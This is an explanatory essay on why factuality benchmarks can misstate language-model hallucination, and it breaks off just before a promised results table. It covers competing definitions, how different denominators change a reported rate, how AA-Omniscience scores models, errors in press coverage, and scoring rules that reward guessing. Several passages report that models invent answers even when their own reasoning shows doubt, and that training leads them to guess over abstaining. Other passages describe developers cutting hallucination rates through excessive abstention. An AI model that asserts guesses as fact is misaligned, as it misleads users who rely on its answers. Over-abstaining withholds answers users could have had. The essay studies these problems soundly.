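# Why factuality benchmarks can miss real hallucination: Goodhart's law in the testing of language models

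## Hallucination, factuality tests and Goodhart's law

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what is likely to come next, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. ChatGPT and other chatbots run on such models. Their text is fluent whether or not it is true, and some of their confident statements are false. Researchers and the companies that train the models call these false statements hallucinations. They estimate how common hallucinations are with factuality benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a scoring method, so that people can compare how often different models produce falsehoods.

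Developers publish their models' scores on factuality benchmarks and work to improve them. Goodhart's law is the observation, from monetary economics, that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people aim at it. If this is true of factuality benchmarks, a model's score can improve while its users receive about as many false answers as before.

### What counts as a hallucination

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe asking three popular chatbots in May 2025 for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third, from MIT in 2007. All three titles and years were wrong; the dissertation dates from 2001. None of the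 chatbots had searched the web.

Each invented title could easily be the title of a real dissertation, and the text gives readers no sign that it isn't. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the same research, defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models".

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns the statistical patterns of a large body of text. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. If the training text hardly mentions a person's birthday, the model cannot infer it from the rest of the text, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. By their analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should hallucinate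 on roughly 20% of birthdays or more. This lower bound does not apply directly to a finished product, because developers then adjust the model in post-training, often to reduce such errors. The analysis still suggests that a model's error rate will depend heavily on how obscure the requested facts are.

The dissertation answers are false about the world, while other errors misrepresent a text that the model was given. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of an article which reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a model's summary which claims that the agency rejected it. A checker needs only the article to catch this error. Groundedness means that the source a statement cites, or the text the model was given, supports the statement.

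A model's answer can be grounded in its source text but false, as when it faithfully summarizes a mistaken article. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from researchers at Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, illustrates the reverse case with a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the document says the games took place and the model answers Paris, the answer is true but contradicts the document.

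A hallucination, defined broadly enough to cover both cases, is a plausible statement by a model that is false or that its cited source or given text does not support. Factuality is narrower and concerns only whether a statement is true of the world. A published "hallucination rate" may use either sense or a mix of the two, and a model that rarely departs from a document it is given may still invent dissertation titles when it has no document.

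### Why researchers disagree about the definition

Bang and colleagues would reject that wide definition. They want to separate hallucination from factuality, and to call a statement a hallucination only if it is inconsistent with the model's training text or its input. Their Olympics examples show how the choice of definition changes what counts as a hallucination.

| The model's answer | True of the world? | A hallucination, for Bang and colleagues? |
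|---|---|---|
| In December 2024, a model whose training text ends in September 2023 names Tokyo (2021) as the latest Summer Olympics | No | No, because the answer agrees with the training text |
| A model names Cape Town as the latest host | No | Yes, because the games have never been there |
| A model answers Paris when the document in question says Mars | Yes | Yes, because the answer contradicts the document |

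Kalai and colleagues treat hallucinations as plausible falsehoods but say their proofs also cover the rival definition, which counts statements with no basis in the training text. They reason that the proofs assume error-free training text, so a false statement cannot be based on that text. Real training text, however, contains many errors. A model that repeats a popular myth from its training text hallucinates by Kalai and colleagues' definition but not by that of Bang and colleagues, who exclude any statement that some part of the training text supports.

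Other definitions are wider or stricter still. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, include logically contradictory content, which brings in errors of reasoning. Cossio reports a formal definition from computability theory. Let *f* be a function that assigns to each input its one correct output. A model hallucinates with respect to *f* if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from *f* on at least one input. It follows as a theorem that every computable model hallucinates with respect to some *f*. This result concerns whether a model can ever be free of error, not how often it errs on the questions people ask it. The definition also seems to make "I don't know" an error wherever a correct answer exists, which few users would accept.

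The training-text definition does little to help a user decide whether to believe an answer. A user who is told in December 2024 that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo has been misinformed, whatever the model's training text contained. Outsiders can also seldom inspect that text, so Bang and colleagues build questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. The definition is more useful to developers, who need to know whether to teach a model to decline when it is unsure or to give it fresh documents. The first reduces hallucinations without adding knowledge, while the second adds knowledge. Confusing hallucination with factuality also affects how researchers describe benchmarks. They often cite TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, as a hallucination benchmark, though Bang and colleagues consider it a test of factuality.

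### From a prompt to a score

Most factuality benchmarks follow the same steps. The builders collect prompts and pair each one with a correct answer, a document, or access to a reference work for checking the reply. They send each prompt to the model being tested, and a grader, either a person or a model, judges whether each reply is right. The builders then turn these verdicts into a percentage.

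Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to give the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn, so a grader would mark all three answers wrong. The model could instead have abstained, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know. A model that always abstained would never state a falsehood but would be useless, so a benchmark's builders have to decide how to score abstentions.

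The main kinds of benchmark differ in what they ask for and in what the grader holds the reply against:

- Short questions with one answer, such as a name or a date, which the grader compares with a single reference.
- Long answers split into claims, where the model writes a passage and the grader checks each factual statement in it separately.
- Summaries checked against a document, where the grader disregards the wider world and looks only for support in the document.
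- Multi-turn conversations, where later replies build on earlier ones, as in the HalluHard benchmark.

In some tests, the only correct reply is to abstain. Bang and colleagues include a task that asks about things that do not exist, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. In their example, the model replies that the shop is known for its unusual collections of novels.

### A score as a proxy

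Users and prospective buyers of a product that runs on a language model care about its deployed error rate, which is how often the model is wrong in its conversations with users. This rate is hard to measure because the conversations are private, many of the questions have no agreed answer on file, and a grader would need to know the subject of each one. A benchmark score is therefore a proxy, a measurable substitute for that rate. The test prompts stand in for users' questions, the reference answers for the truth, and the grader for a careful reader with time to check. The test set-up also stands in for the product, which may behave differently. For example, the three dissertation answers came from chatbots that were not searching the web, and the same chatbots might well have found the right title with search switched on.

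A model's error rate on a benchmark can be far from its error rate in use even when nobody games the benchmark. Suppose a model gets 2% of questions about famous people wrong, and 20% of questions about minor court rulings. A benchmark that asks only about famous people would correctly give an error rate of 2%. A law firm that asks only about minor rulings would see 20%, and a firm that splits its questions evenly between the two kinds would see 11%. If the firms used the 2% as a forecast, it would be too low by a factor of ten for the first and more than five for the second.

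A test is valid for a purpose when its scores support the conclusion that someone wants to draw from them, so a test can be valid for one use and worthless for another. Bang and colleagues' Wikipedia questions suit a developer who wants to know whether a model contradicts text it has probably trained on, but they were not built to predict errors about last week's news. Consistent scores don't make a test valid, since a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos light is consistent but wrong. Bang and colleagues include both stable results on repeated runs and resemblance to real use in their criteria for a good benchmark, and a test can easily meet the first while failing the second.

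### Goodhart's law

A valid proxy can stop being valid because people adopt it. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they adopted targets for the quantity of money. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country chose the measure with the most stable past relationship to national income, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 might have accounted for some of the decline, but he found it remarkable that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

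Charles Goodhart stated his law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. As *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) words it, a statistical pattern that people have observed "will tend to collapse" when someone leans on it to control something. The biographical page *Charles Goodhart* quotes a blunter version from his book *Monetary Theory and Practice*, without the words "tend to". The milder wording is safer, because Goodhart himself describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation rather than deeper analysis.

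Goodhart's law holds because people change their behavior to meet a target. The old relationship between the measure and what it tracked held only while they behaved as before. Goodhart adds that authorities like to show that they have met the targets they set, so they may overlook manipulation.

Hennessy and Goodhart turned the idea into a small model, which a lender's scoring formula can illustrate. Suppose the published formula gives one item, such as reported savings, a weight of 2. Exaggerating that item by an amount *a* adds 2*a* to an applicant's score but takes time and risk worth 2*a*². The net gain, 2*a* − 2*a*², is largest at *a* = 0.5, so every applicant who reasons this way gains one point without becoming a better borrower. In general, for a weight *β* and time and risk worth (*c*/2)*a*², the score rises by *β*²/*c*. Doubling the weight quadruples the inflation, so the figures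 that count most toward a decision become the most inflated. A lender who knows *c* can subtract the extra point and predict as well as before, but readers of a published benchmark score seldom know how much to subtract.

Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry on open scholarship, cites page 308 of *‘Improving ratings’*, her paper on the growth of audit in British universities. Her version is more absolute than Goodhart's and applies to any measure, whereas he was talking about a statistical relationship that a government tries to exploit.

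The American psychologist Donald Campbell stated a similar law in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he had presented in Hungary in 1974. He wrote that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely the indicator is to "distort and corrupt" the activity that it should be tracking. This second effect goes further than Goodhart's law. The number becomes less informative, and the activity it measures may also get worse. Campbell took his evidence seriously but admitted that most of it was anecdotal.

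One of his cases comes from Texarkana, where private contractors used teaching machines and individual lessons to teach children who had fallen behind at school. The contractors' pay depended on how much each pupil's test score rose. An outside evaluator discovered that they had been teaching the answers to particular questions on the final test. The contractors replied that everyone had agreed to define the goal as higher scores on that test, and that they had delivered them. Campbell thought achievement tests might well be good indicators under ordinary teaching aimed at general competence, but that they stop being good indicators when the scores themselves become the aim.

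Benchmark builders know about this problem, and Bang and colleagues cite Goodhart's law when they warn against tests that encourage "narrow optimization for the benchmark itself". Several mechanisms can produce the effect (one well-known classification lists four), and only some of them involve anything as deliberate as what happened in Texarkana.

Suppose a developer announces that its new model hallucinates 40% less than the last one. Users may see fewer false or unsupported statements, or the improvement may be mostly limited to the test. It is best to check first whether the percentage measures wrong statements or replies that contain an error, then how the scoring rule treats guesses when the model could have abstained, how closely the questions resemble what users ask, and how reliable the grader is. These checks apply even to a test that nobody has tried to beat. After that, it makes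 sense to ask whether developers have been aiming at the test, and to read the developer's own documents with these points in mind. The last step is to look for results from outsiders who tested the deployed product. If these are missing or too limited, the remaining option is to build one's own test.

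## What a reported hallucination rate counts

A hallucination rate is one count divided by another. The numerator may count wrong answers, wrong statements within answers, or replies containing any mistake. The denominator may count all questions, only those the model tried to answer, or only those it did not answer correctly. Two people can therefore correctly calculate very different rates from the same answers.

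### Three denominators for one set of answers

Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models, gpt-5-thinking-mini and the older o4-mini, in the company's plain-language account of their research. The test was SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one right answer each. Out of every 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 right and 26 wrong and abstained on 52. The older model got 24 right and 75 wrong and abstained on one.

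OpenAI divides the number of wrong answers by the total number of questions and treats the result as the hallucination rate. One could instead divide by the number of questions the model attempted, which is 48 out of every 100 for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 99 for o4-mini. One could also divide by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined to answer, which is 78 out of every 100 for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 76 for o4-mini.

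| Measure | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, as a share of all questions (accuracy) | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of attempted questions | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

o4-mini is slightly better than gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy but clearly worse on all three error rates. Per 100 questions, it gave 2 more right answers and 49 more wrong ones. A score that counts only right answers, as accuracy does, rewards guessing because it does not penalize wrong answers.

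The size of the improvement also depends on the denominator. From the older model to the newer one, wrong answers fell by 65% as a share of all questions but by less than 30% as a share of attempted questions, and a company could truthfully advertise either number.

Each rate suits a different purpose. The share of all questions that receive a false answer shows how often people who ask such questions will be given one. The share of attempted questions answered falsely is more useful for judging whether to believe an answer already given, and by this measure even gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong more often than right. The share of false answers among questions not answered correctly shows how often a model makes something up when it lacks the answer. On SimpleQA, o4-mini nearly always did, while gpt-5-thinking-mini did so about a third of the time.

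### Wrong statements and faulty replies

A SimpleQA reply contains one fact, so counting wrong facts and counting wrong replies give the same result. A reply of several paragraphs may contain dozens of facts, so a tester has to choose between two rates. The claim-level error rate is the share of factual statements that are wrong. The response-level error rate is the share of replies that contain at least one wrong statement.

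If each statement has the same probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, then all *n* statements in a reply are right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the response-level rate is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When 2% of statements are wrong, that rate is 6% for replies of three statements, 18% for replies of ten and 33% for replies of twenty. A developer could therefore cut the rate from 33% to 18% by making replies half as long, without making the model any more accurate.

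OpenAI reported both rates for GPT-5.2 Thinking in its system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its tests. According to Lyubimova, who summarized the card for the news site Aigazine, 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its responses had at least one major error. OpenAI used prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, and a grading model with web access looked for errors.

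If 0.8% of claims are wrong, 5.8% of replies contain an error, and errors are independent, then 1 − (1 − 0.008)ⁿ = 0.058, which gives an average of *n* ≈ 7.4 claims per reply. That is close to the shortest average length that could produce these figures. If 58 of 1,000 replies are faulty, they contain at least 58 wrong claims, and at an error rate of 0.8% that takes at least 7,250 claims, or 7.25 per reply. If errors cluster in the same replies, the average reply must be longer than 7.4 claims.

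Real errors tend to cluster because the statements in a reply share a subject and build on one another. A model that confuses two chemists with the same surname will probably get the birthplace, the university and the prize wrong together. Subjects also differ in difficulty, so a model might write a hundred replies about photosynthesis without an error and then make four mistakes in one about a village council. If GPT-5.2's replies contained twenty claims each, a hundred replies would hold 2,000 claims, 16 of them wrong. Independent errors would affect about 15 of the replies. If the 16 errors fell in only 5.8 replies, each of those would contain nearly three.

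Part of that gap may come from different standards for counting errors rather than from clustering. Lyubimova's response figure covers only major errors, while the claim-level figure may also include minor ones.

The apparent size of an improvement also depends on the unit. For the previous model, GPT-5.1 Thinking, Lyubimova gives hallucination rates of 1.5% by claim and 8.8% by response. From that model to its successor, the claim-level rate fell by 47% and the response-level rate by 34%. She says hallucinations fell by "roughly 30 to 40 percent" but doesn't name the unit.

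Claim-level rates are also flawed, because a model can lower them by adding true statements that nobody needs. If a reply about a little-known composer makes ten claims and two are false, its claim-level error rate is 20%. If the model adds ten safe remarks, such as that Vienna is in Austria and that a string quartet has four players, the rate falls to 10%. The longer reply still contains the same two false claims, so the response-level rate does not change.

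Padding lowers the claim-level rate and brevity lowers the reply-level rate, so comparing two models requires both rates and the average number of claims per reply. Multiplying the claim-level rate by that average gives the average number of false claims per reply. In the composer example, this number is two both before and after the padding.

### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, publishes one of the most widely quoted hallucination rates. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark that produces it. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics.

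An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative academic and industry sources, then revised or discarded the poor ones. One draft question was which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases do, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because it tested knowledge of one web page, not of the subject. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure the final set was hard. They concede that having GPT-5 write all the questions may favor models from the same family, and that the questions are all in English and lean toward English-speaking countries.

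The model under test gets no documents and no search tool. Its instructions ask for just the answer, and tell it that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. A second model then assigns one of four grades. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, the grades work as follows:

- "24.8" is correct.
- "25" is partially correct, because it is accurate but not precise enough.
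- "28.0" is incorrect.
- A reply that the model isn't certain of the value counts as not attempted.

A hedged guess can also count as not attempted, which is neither a success nor an error. In one of the grader's sample cases, the model replies that it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but that it could have been either of two philosophers, one of whom is correct.

Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. The headline score, the Omniscience Index, is

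100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

so it runs from −100, when every answer is wrong, to +100, when every answer is right. Zero means as many right answers as wrong ones. When the benchmark came out, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, managed 4.8. A model that refused every question would also score zero and would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues admit this and suggest that a later version could deduct half a point for a wrong answer instead of a full one. They add that no model behaved this way, since even the most reticent attempted 42% of the questions.

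The hallucination rate is a separate figure:

*i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The denominator here is the number of questions not answered correctly, as it was for the 33% and 99% on SimpleQA, except that it now also includes partially correct answers. An advantage of this rate is that adding easy questions that the model gets right does not lower it. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. If the testers delete 30 of the questions it got right, the rate stays at 25%, although accuracy drops from 60% to 43%.

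The drawback is that a model can look worse because it has learned something. Suppose the same model, back on the full set of 100, learns the answers to 20 questions it used to decline. It now gets 80 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 10. Its hallucination rate has doubled to 50%, though it gives as many wrong answers as before.

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, got 16% of the original questions right and had a hallucination rate of 26%, while xAI's Grok 4 got 39% right and had a rate of 64%. Out of every 100 questions, Haiku therefore gave wrong answers to about 22 (26% of the 84 it didn't answer correctly) and Grok 4 to about 39 (64% of 61). Leaving aside partially correct answers, 58% of Haiku's answers were wrong (22 out of 38), against 50% of Grok 4's (39 out of 78). A user had more reason to doubt an answer from Haiku, even though its hallucination rate was less than half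 as high. Jackson and colleagues suggest that cautious models with little knowledge may suit products that can pass a question on to a search tool, which seems right, since a refusal does little harm there.

A model that knows almost nothing can still have an excellent hallucination rate. MiniCPM5-1B ranked first on an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, with a rate of 1%. Its name indicates about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned), which is tiny by current standards. It presumably declined to answer nearly every question.

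In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1 of the benchmark. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the changes. The company dropped questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models, along with 600 that it had already published. It also added new questions and corrected others that were ambiguous or mistaken, and the set now has 3,000. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna replaced Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader, and the headline score is now called the Net Score. The formulas are the same, but the company warns against comparing scores across versions, and most models score lower on the new one.

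### Recovering the counts for Gemini 4 Carbon

On the company's results page for the new version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest Net Score in early November 2026, at 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Those two numbers are enough to work out how many questions it got right and wrong. Write *N* for the Net Score divided by 100, *H* for the hallucination rate, and *c* and *i* for the shares of all questions that are right and wrong. The definitions give

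*N* = *c* − *i* and *H* = *i* / (1 − *c*)

and substituting the second into the first gives

*c* = (*N* + *H*) / (1 + *H*)

For Carbon this is 0.65 / 1.11, so the model got about 58.6% of the questions right. It got 58.6 − 54, or about 4.6%, wrong. The remaining 37% are abstentions and partially correct answers, which can't be separated without a third figure, so the abstention rate is at most 37%.

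The same method works for other models whenever two of the three figures (accuracy, Net Score and hallucination rate) are public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on version 1.1, at 68%, and a Net Score of 46, so it must have got 22% of the questions wrong. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap model that anyone can download, Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* gives 43% accuracy and a Net Score of 5.

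| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partially correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of answers that were right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 69% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 38% | 19% | 67% | 47% |

The table helps explain the hallucination rate, but it is a poor guide to how far apart the models are because the DeepSeek figures may come from the older question set. Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek have almost identical hallucination rates, although Fable 5.1 gave a wrong answer to about a fifth of the questions and DeepSeek to more than a third. The similar rates mean only that both models usually guess when they don't know the answer, though Fable 5.1 lacks the answer less often.

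### How press reports lose the denominator

Voss (2026), *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, credits its figure for Carbon to Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis's own page gives 11% for Carbon and 4% for a different Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, so Voss has probably attached Argon's figure to Carbon. Voss describes 4.2% as the lowest rate among models that got at least 45% of the questions right, which fits Argon. Argon was not among the top three models by Net Score, so its Net Score was at most 46, and with a 4% hallucination rate that puts its accuracy below 49%.

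The mistake would mislead anyone who did the arithmetic. A Net Score of 54 with a hallucination rate of 4.2% implies that 1.9% of all answers were wrong, less than half the 4.6% that follows from the company's figures. Voss also writes that the model hallucinates 4.2% of the time "on factual questions", but the hallucination rate is a share of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, not of all questions. Few readers would notice, because for this model 4.2% happens to be close to the true share of wrong answers.

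Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) makes a different mistake. It confuses the highest Net Score with the lowest hallucination score and calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but on the company's page that model is Argon. The article also treats a score of 54 out of 100 as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable. However, 37 of the missing 46 points come from abstentions and partial answers. The other 9 come from wrong answers, each of which loses the point the model could have earned and another as a penalty.

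DeepSeek's model hallucinated on 67% of the questions it did not answer correctly, which is 38% of all questions. Tom's Hardware's article reports that it "hallucinated 67% of non-answers", which cannot be literally true, since a model that gives no answer has stated nothing false.

The gap between the two readings was even wider for Google's earlier Gemini 3 models. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning* gives Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate as 88% and correctly explains that the denominator is all non-correct attempts, including refusals. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that the model beat Grok 4's accuracy by 14 points, which puts Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy at 53%. It therefore gave wrong answers to 88% of the remaining 47%, or about 41% of all questions. The 53% and 88% cannot both be shares of all questions,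 because they add up to more than 100%. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash er smart*, a Norwegian article about a sister model with a rate of 91%, warns that this does not mean 91% of its answers are false.

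## Scoring rules that reward guessing

When Gemini 4 Carbon lacks an answer, it rarely gives a false one, while Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash usually do. Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests encourage this guessing, because most score a wrong answer no lower than an abstention. Their argument begins with why a newly pretrained model makes errors at all.

### Why pretraining produces errors

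Kalai and colleagues begin with a task that seems easier than writing true statements, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the kind of text the model learns to imitate, all of it true, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are *E* plausible falsehoods, a statement passes as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*. Kalai and colleagues prove that

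*e* ≥ 2*m* − *V*/*E* − *δ*

where *e* is the share of the model's own output that is false, *m* is the share of the test statements it misjudges, and *V* is the number of valid statements. The last term, *δ*, is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off and the share of the real text that those same statements make up.

If the model wrongly passes a tenth of the falsehoods, each of them has a probability above the cut-off of 1/*E*, so together they take up more than a tenth of its output. If it wrongly rejects true statements that make up a tenth of the text, then a tenth of its output, give or take *δ*, lies below the cut-off. True statements below the cut-off can make up at most *V*/*E* of the output, so nearly all of that tenth is false. Either mistake therefore makes about a tenth or more of the output false. The bound has a factor of two because true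 statements and falsehoods each make up only half of the test.

Suppose the training sample lacks a certain person's birthday and the model never abstains. If it spreads its guesses evenly, it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364. It therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and misjudges half the test. The bound on its error rate is 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%, and its actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

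If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training data, a model can be expected to hallucinate on about 20% of birthdays. This rule comes from a related theorem, whose correction terms shrink as the training set grows. For a model with *δ* = 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate in this example is about 18% with 100 million training examples, but only about 8% with one million. Kalai and colleagues also construct a model whose error rate is close to the share of facts that appear once, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum.

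The theorems assume error-free training text, which if anything favors the model. Their assumption that *δ* is small matters more. It usually is small after pretraining, because a model with a large *δ* could fit its text better by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. But a program that looked up a fixed list of answers, did arithmetic and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would have a large *δ* and imitate ordinary writing poorly. An earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala has this condition in its title, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). A calibrated model is one whose probabilities match how often things happen.

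Post-training can break that match, and nothing in the theorems stops a developer from using it to teach a model to abstain.

### Tests that give no credit for abstaining

Under right-or-wrong grading, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so 3,650 such guesses would score about ten points, while answering "I don't know" every time would score zero. Search tools don't change this, since guessing still has the higher expected score whenever the search fails to find the answer.

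In mid-2025 Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks that feed influential leaderboards or have become leaderboards themselves. They included GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from dozens of fields). Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a model grade replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, and one that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a reply with invented facts.

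Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that this does not measure hallucination. A model that got every question wrong and claimed 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

None of the ten is a factuality benchmark. Kalai and colleagues argue that a developer who reduces guessing may do better on one hallucination test and worse on all the tests that buyers and journalists look at first. Their survey covers what the tests reward, but includes no experiment on whether those rewards changed any model's behavior. They say that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but set the wrong incentives.

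### Training that rewards only right answers

More direct evidence comes from reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training that rewards a model for good replies. One common form uses right-or-wrong grading, in which the model gets a reward if a checker finds its final answer correct and nothing otherwise. Researchers can compare models before and after this training.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, have no known answer or ask about events after the model's training. The math and science questions are existing problems with everything before the final question deleted.

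Most of the 20 models struggled to recognize unanswerable questions. They recognized nearly all of them in one dataset and almost none in a medical one. Increasing the size of Meta's Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference. Two models trained further for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they came from. They often made up the missing information even when their written reasoning expressed doubt. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of post-training, and found that the stage with checkable rewards reduced abstention.

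These results fit Kalai and colleagues' account, with some reservations. Nobody could answer these questions as posed, whereas Kalai and colleagues are mainly concerned with questions that have an answer the model doesn't know. The grader, a small model, agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the measured levels are out of date, though the effect of training may not be.

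*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found similar results in mathematics. Standard reinforcement learning made models more likely to answer unsolvable problems. Making 10% of the training problems unsolvable largely fixed this with little loss of accuracy, but making 50% unsolvable could hurt performance on ordinary problems. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models seem to register internally that a problem has no solution but still fail to say so. If so, at least some of the guessing is a habit that training could change.

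### A penalty that depends on confidence

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, or *p* > *t*. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

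Examiners have long used similar rules. Tests such as India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT have deducted marks for wrong answers or, equivalently, given partial credit for blanks.

Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 questions. It can reliably answer 600 and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 400 correctly. If it guesses, it gets 700 right and 300 wrong on average. If it abstains on those 400, it gets 600 right and none wrong.

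| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed before answering pays | Score if it guesses | Score if it abstains when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | Any | 700 | 600 |
| 1 | 50% | 400 | 600 |
| 3 | 75% | −200 | 600 |

Guessing and abstaining earn the same score when each wrong answer loses 1/3 of a point, because 700 − 300/3 = 600. A penalty of 1/3 corresponds to a confidence threshold of 25%, which is the model's chance of guessing right.

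The Omniscience Index uses this rule with a threshold of 50%, but as a separate test. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty added to mainstream tests and the threshold given to the model. Without a stated threshold, developers could argue indefinitely about how cautious a model should be, and no single model would be best for everyone.

### Abstaining too much

Threshold scoring gives zero to a model that abstains on every question, 600 points fewer than the careful model earns. Milder over-abstention is harder to notice and can make a hallucination rate look very good.

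Suppose a model has a 99% chance of answering each of 300 questions correctly and a 90% chance on each of another 300. If it answers them all, it should get about 567 right and 33 wrong. If its developer trains it to abstain on the second group, it should get about 297 right and 3 wrong. The developer can truthfully announce that false answers have fallen by 91%, but users have lost 270 right answers. If each right answer earns 1 point and each wrong answer loses 1, abstaining lowers the score from 534 to 294. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the score falls from 468 to 288. The two versions tie, at 270, only when the penalty is 9 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 90%.

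Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, produced this trade-off in real models. They trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on hard math problems. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, with a deduction for a wrong answer that differed from copy to copy. The last three columns below show the points each copy would earn per 100 questions, calculated from its shares of right and wrong answers.

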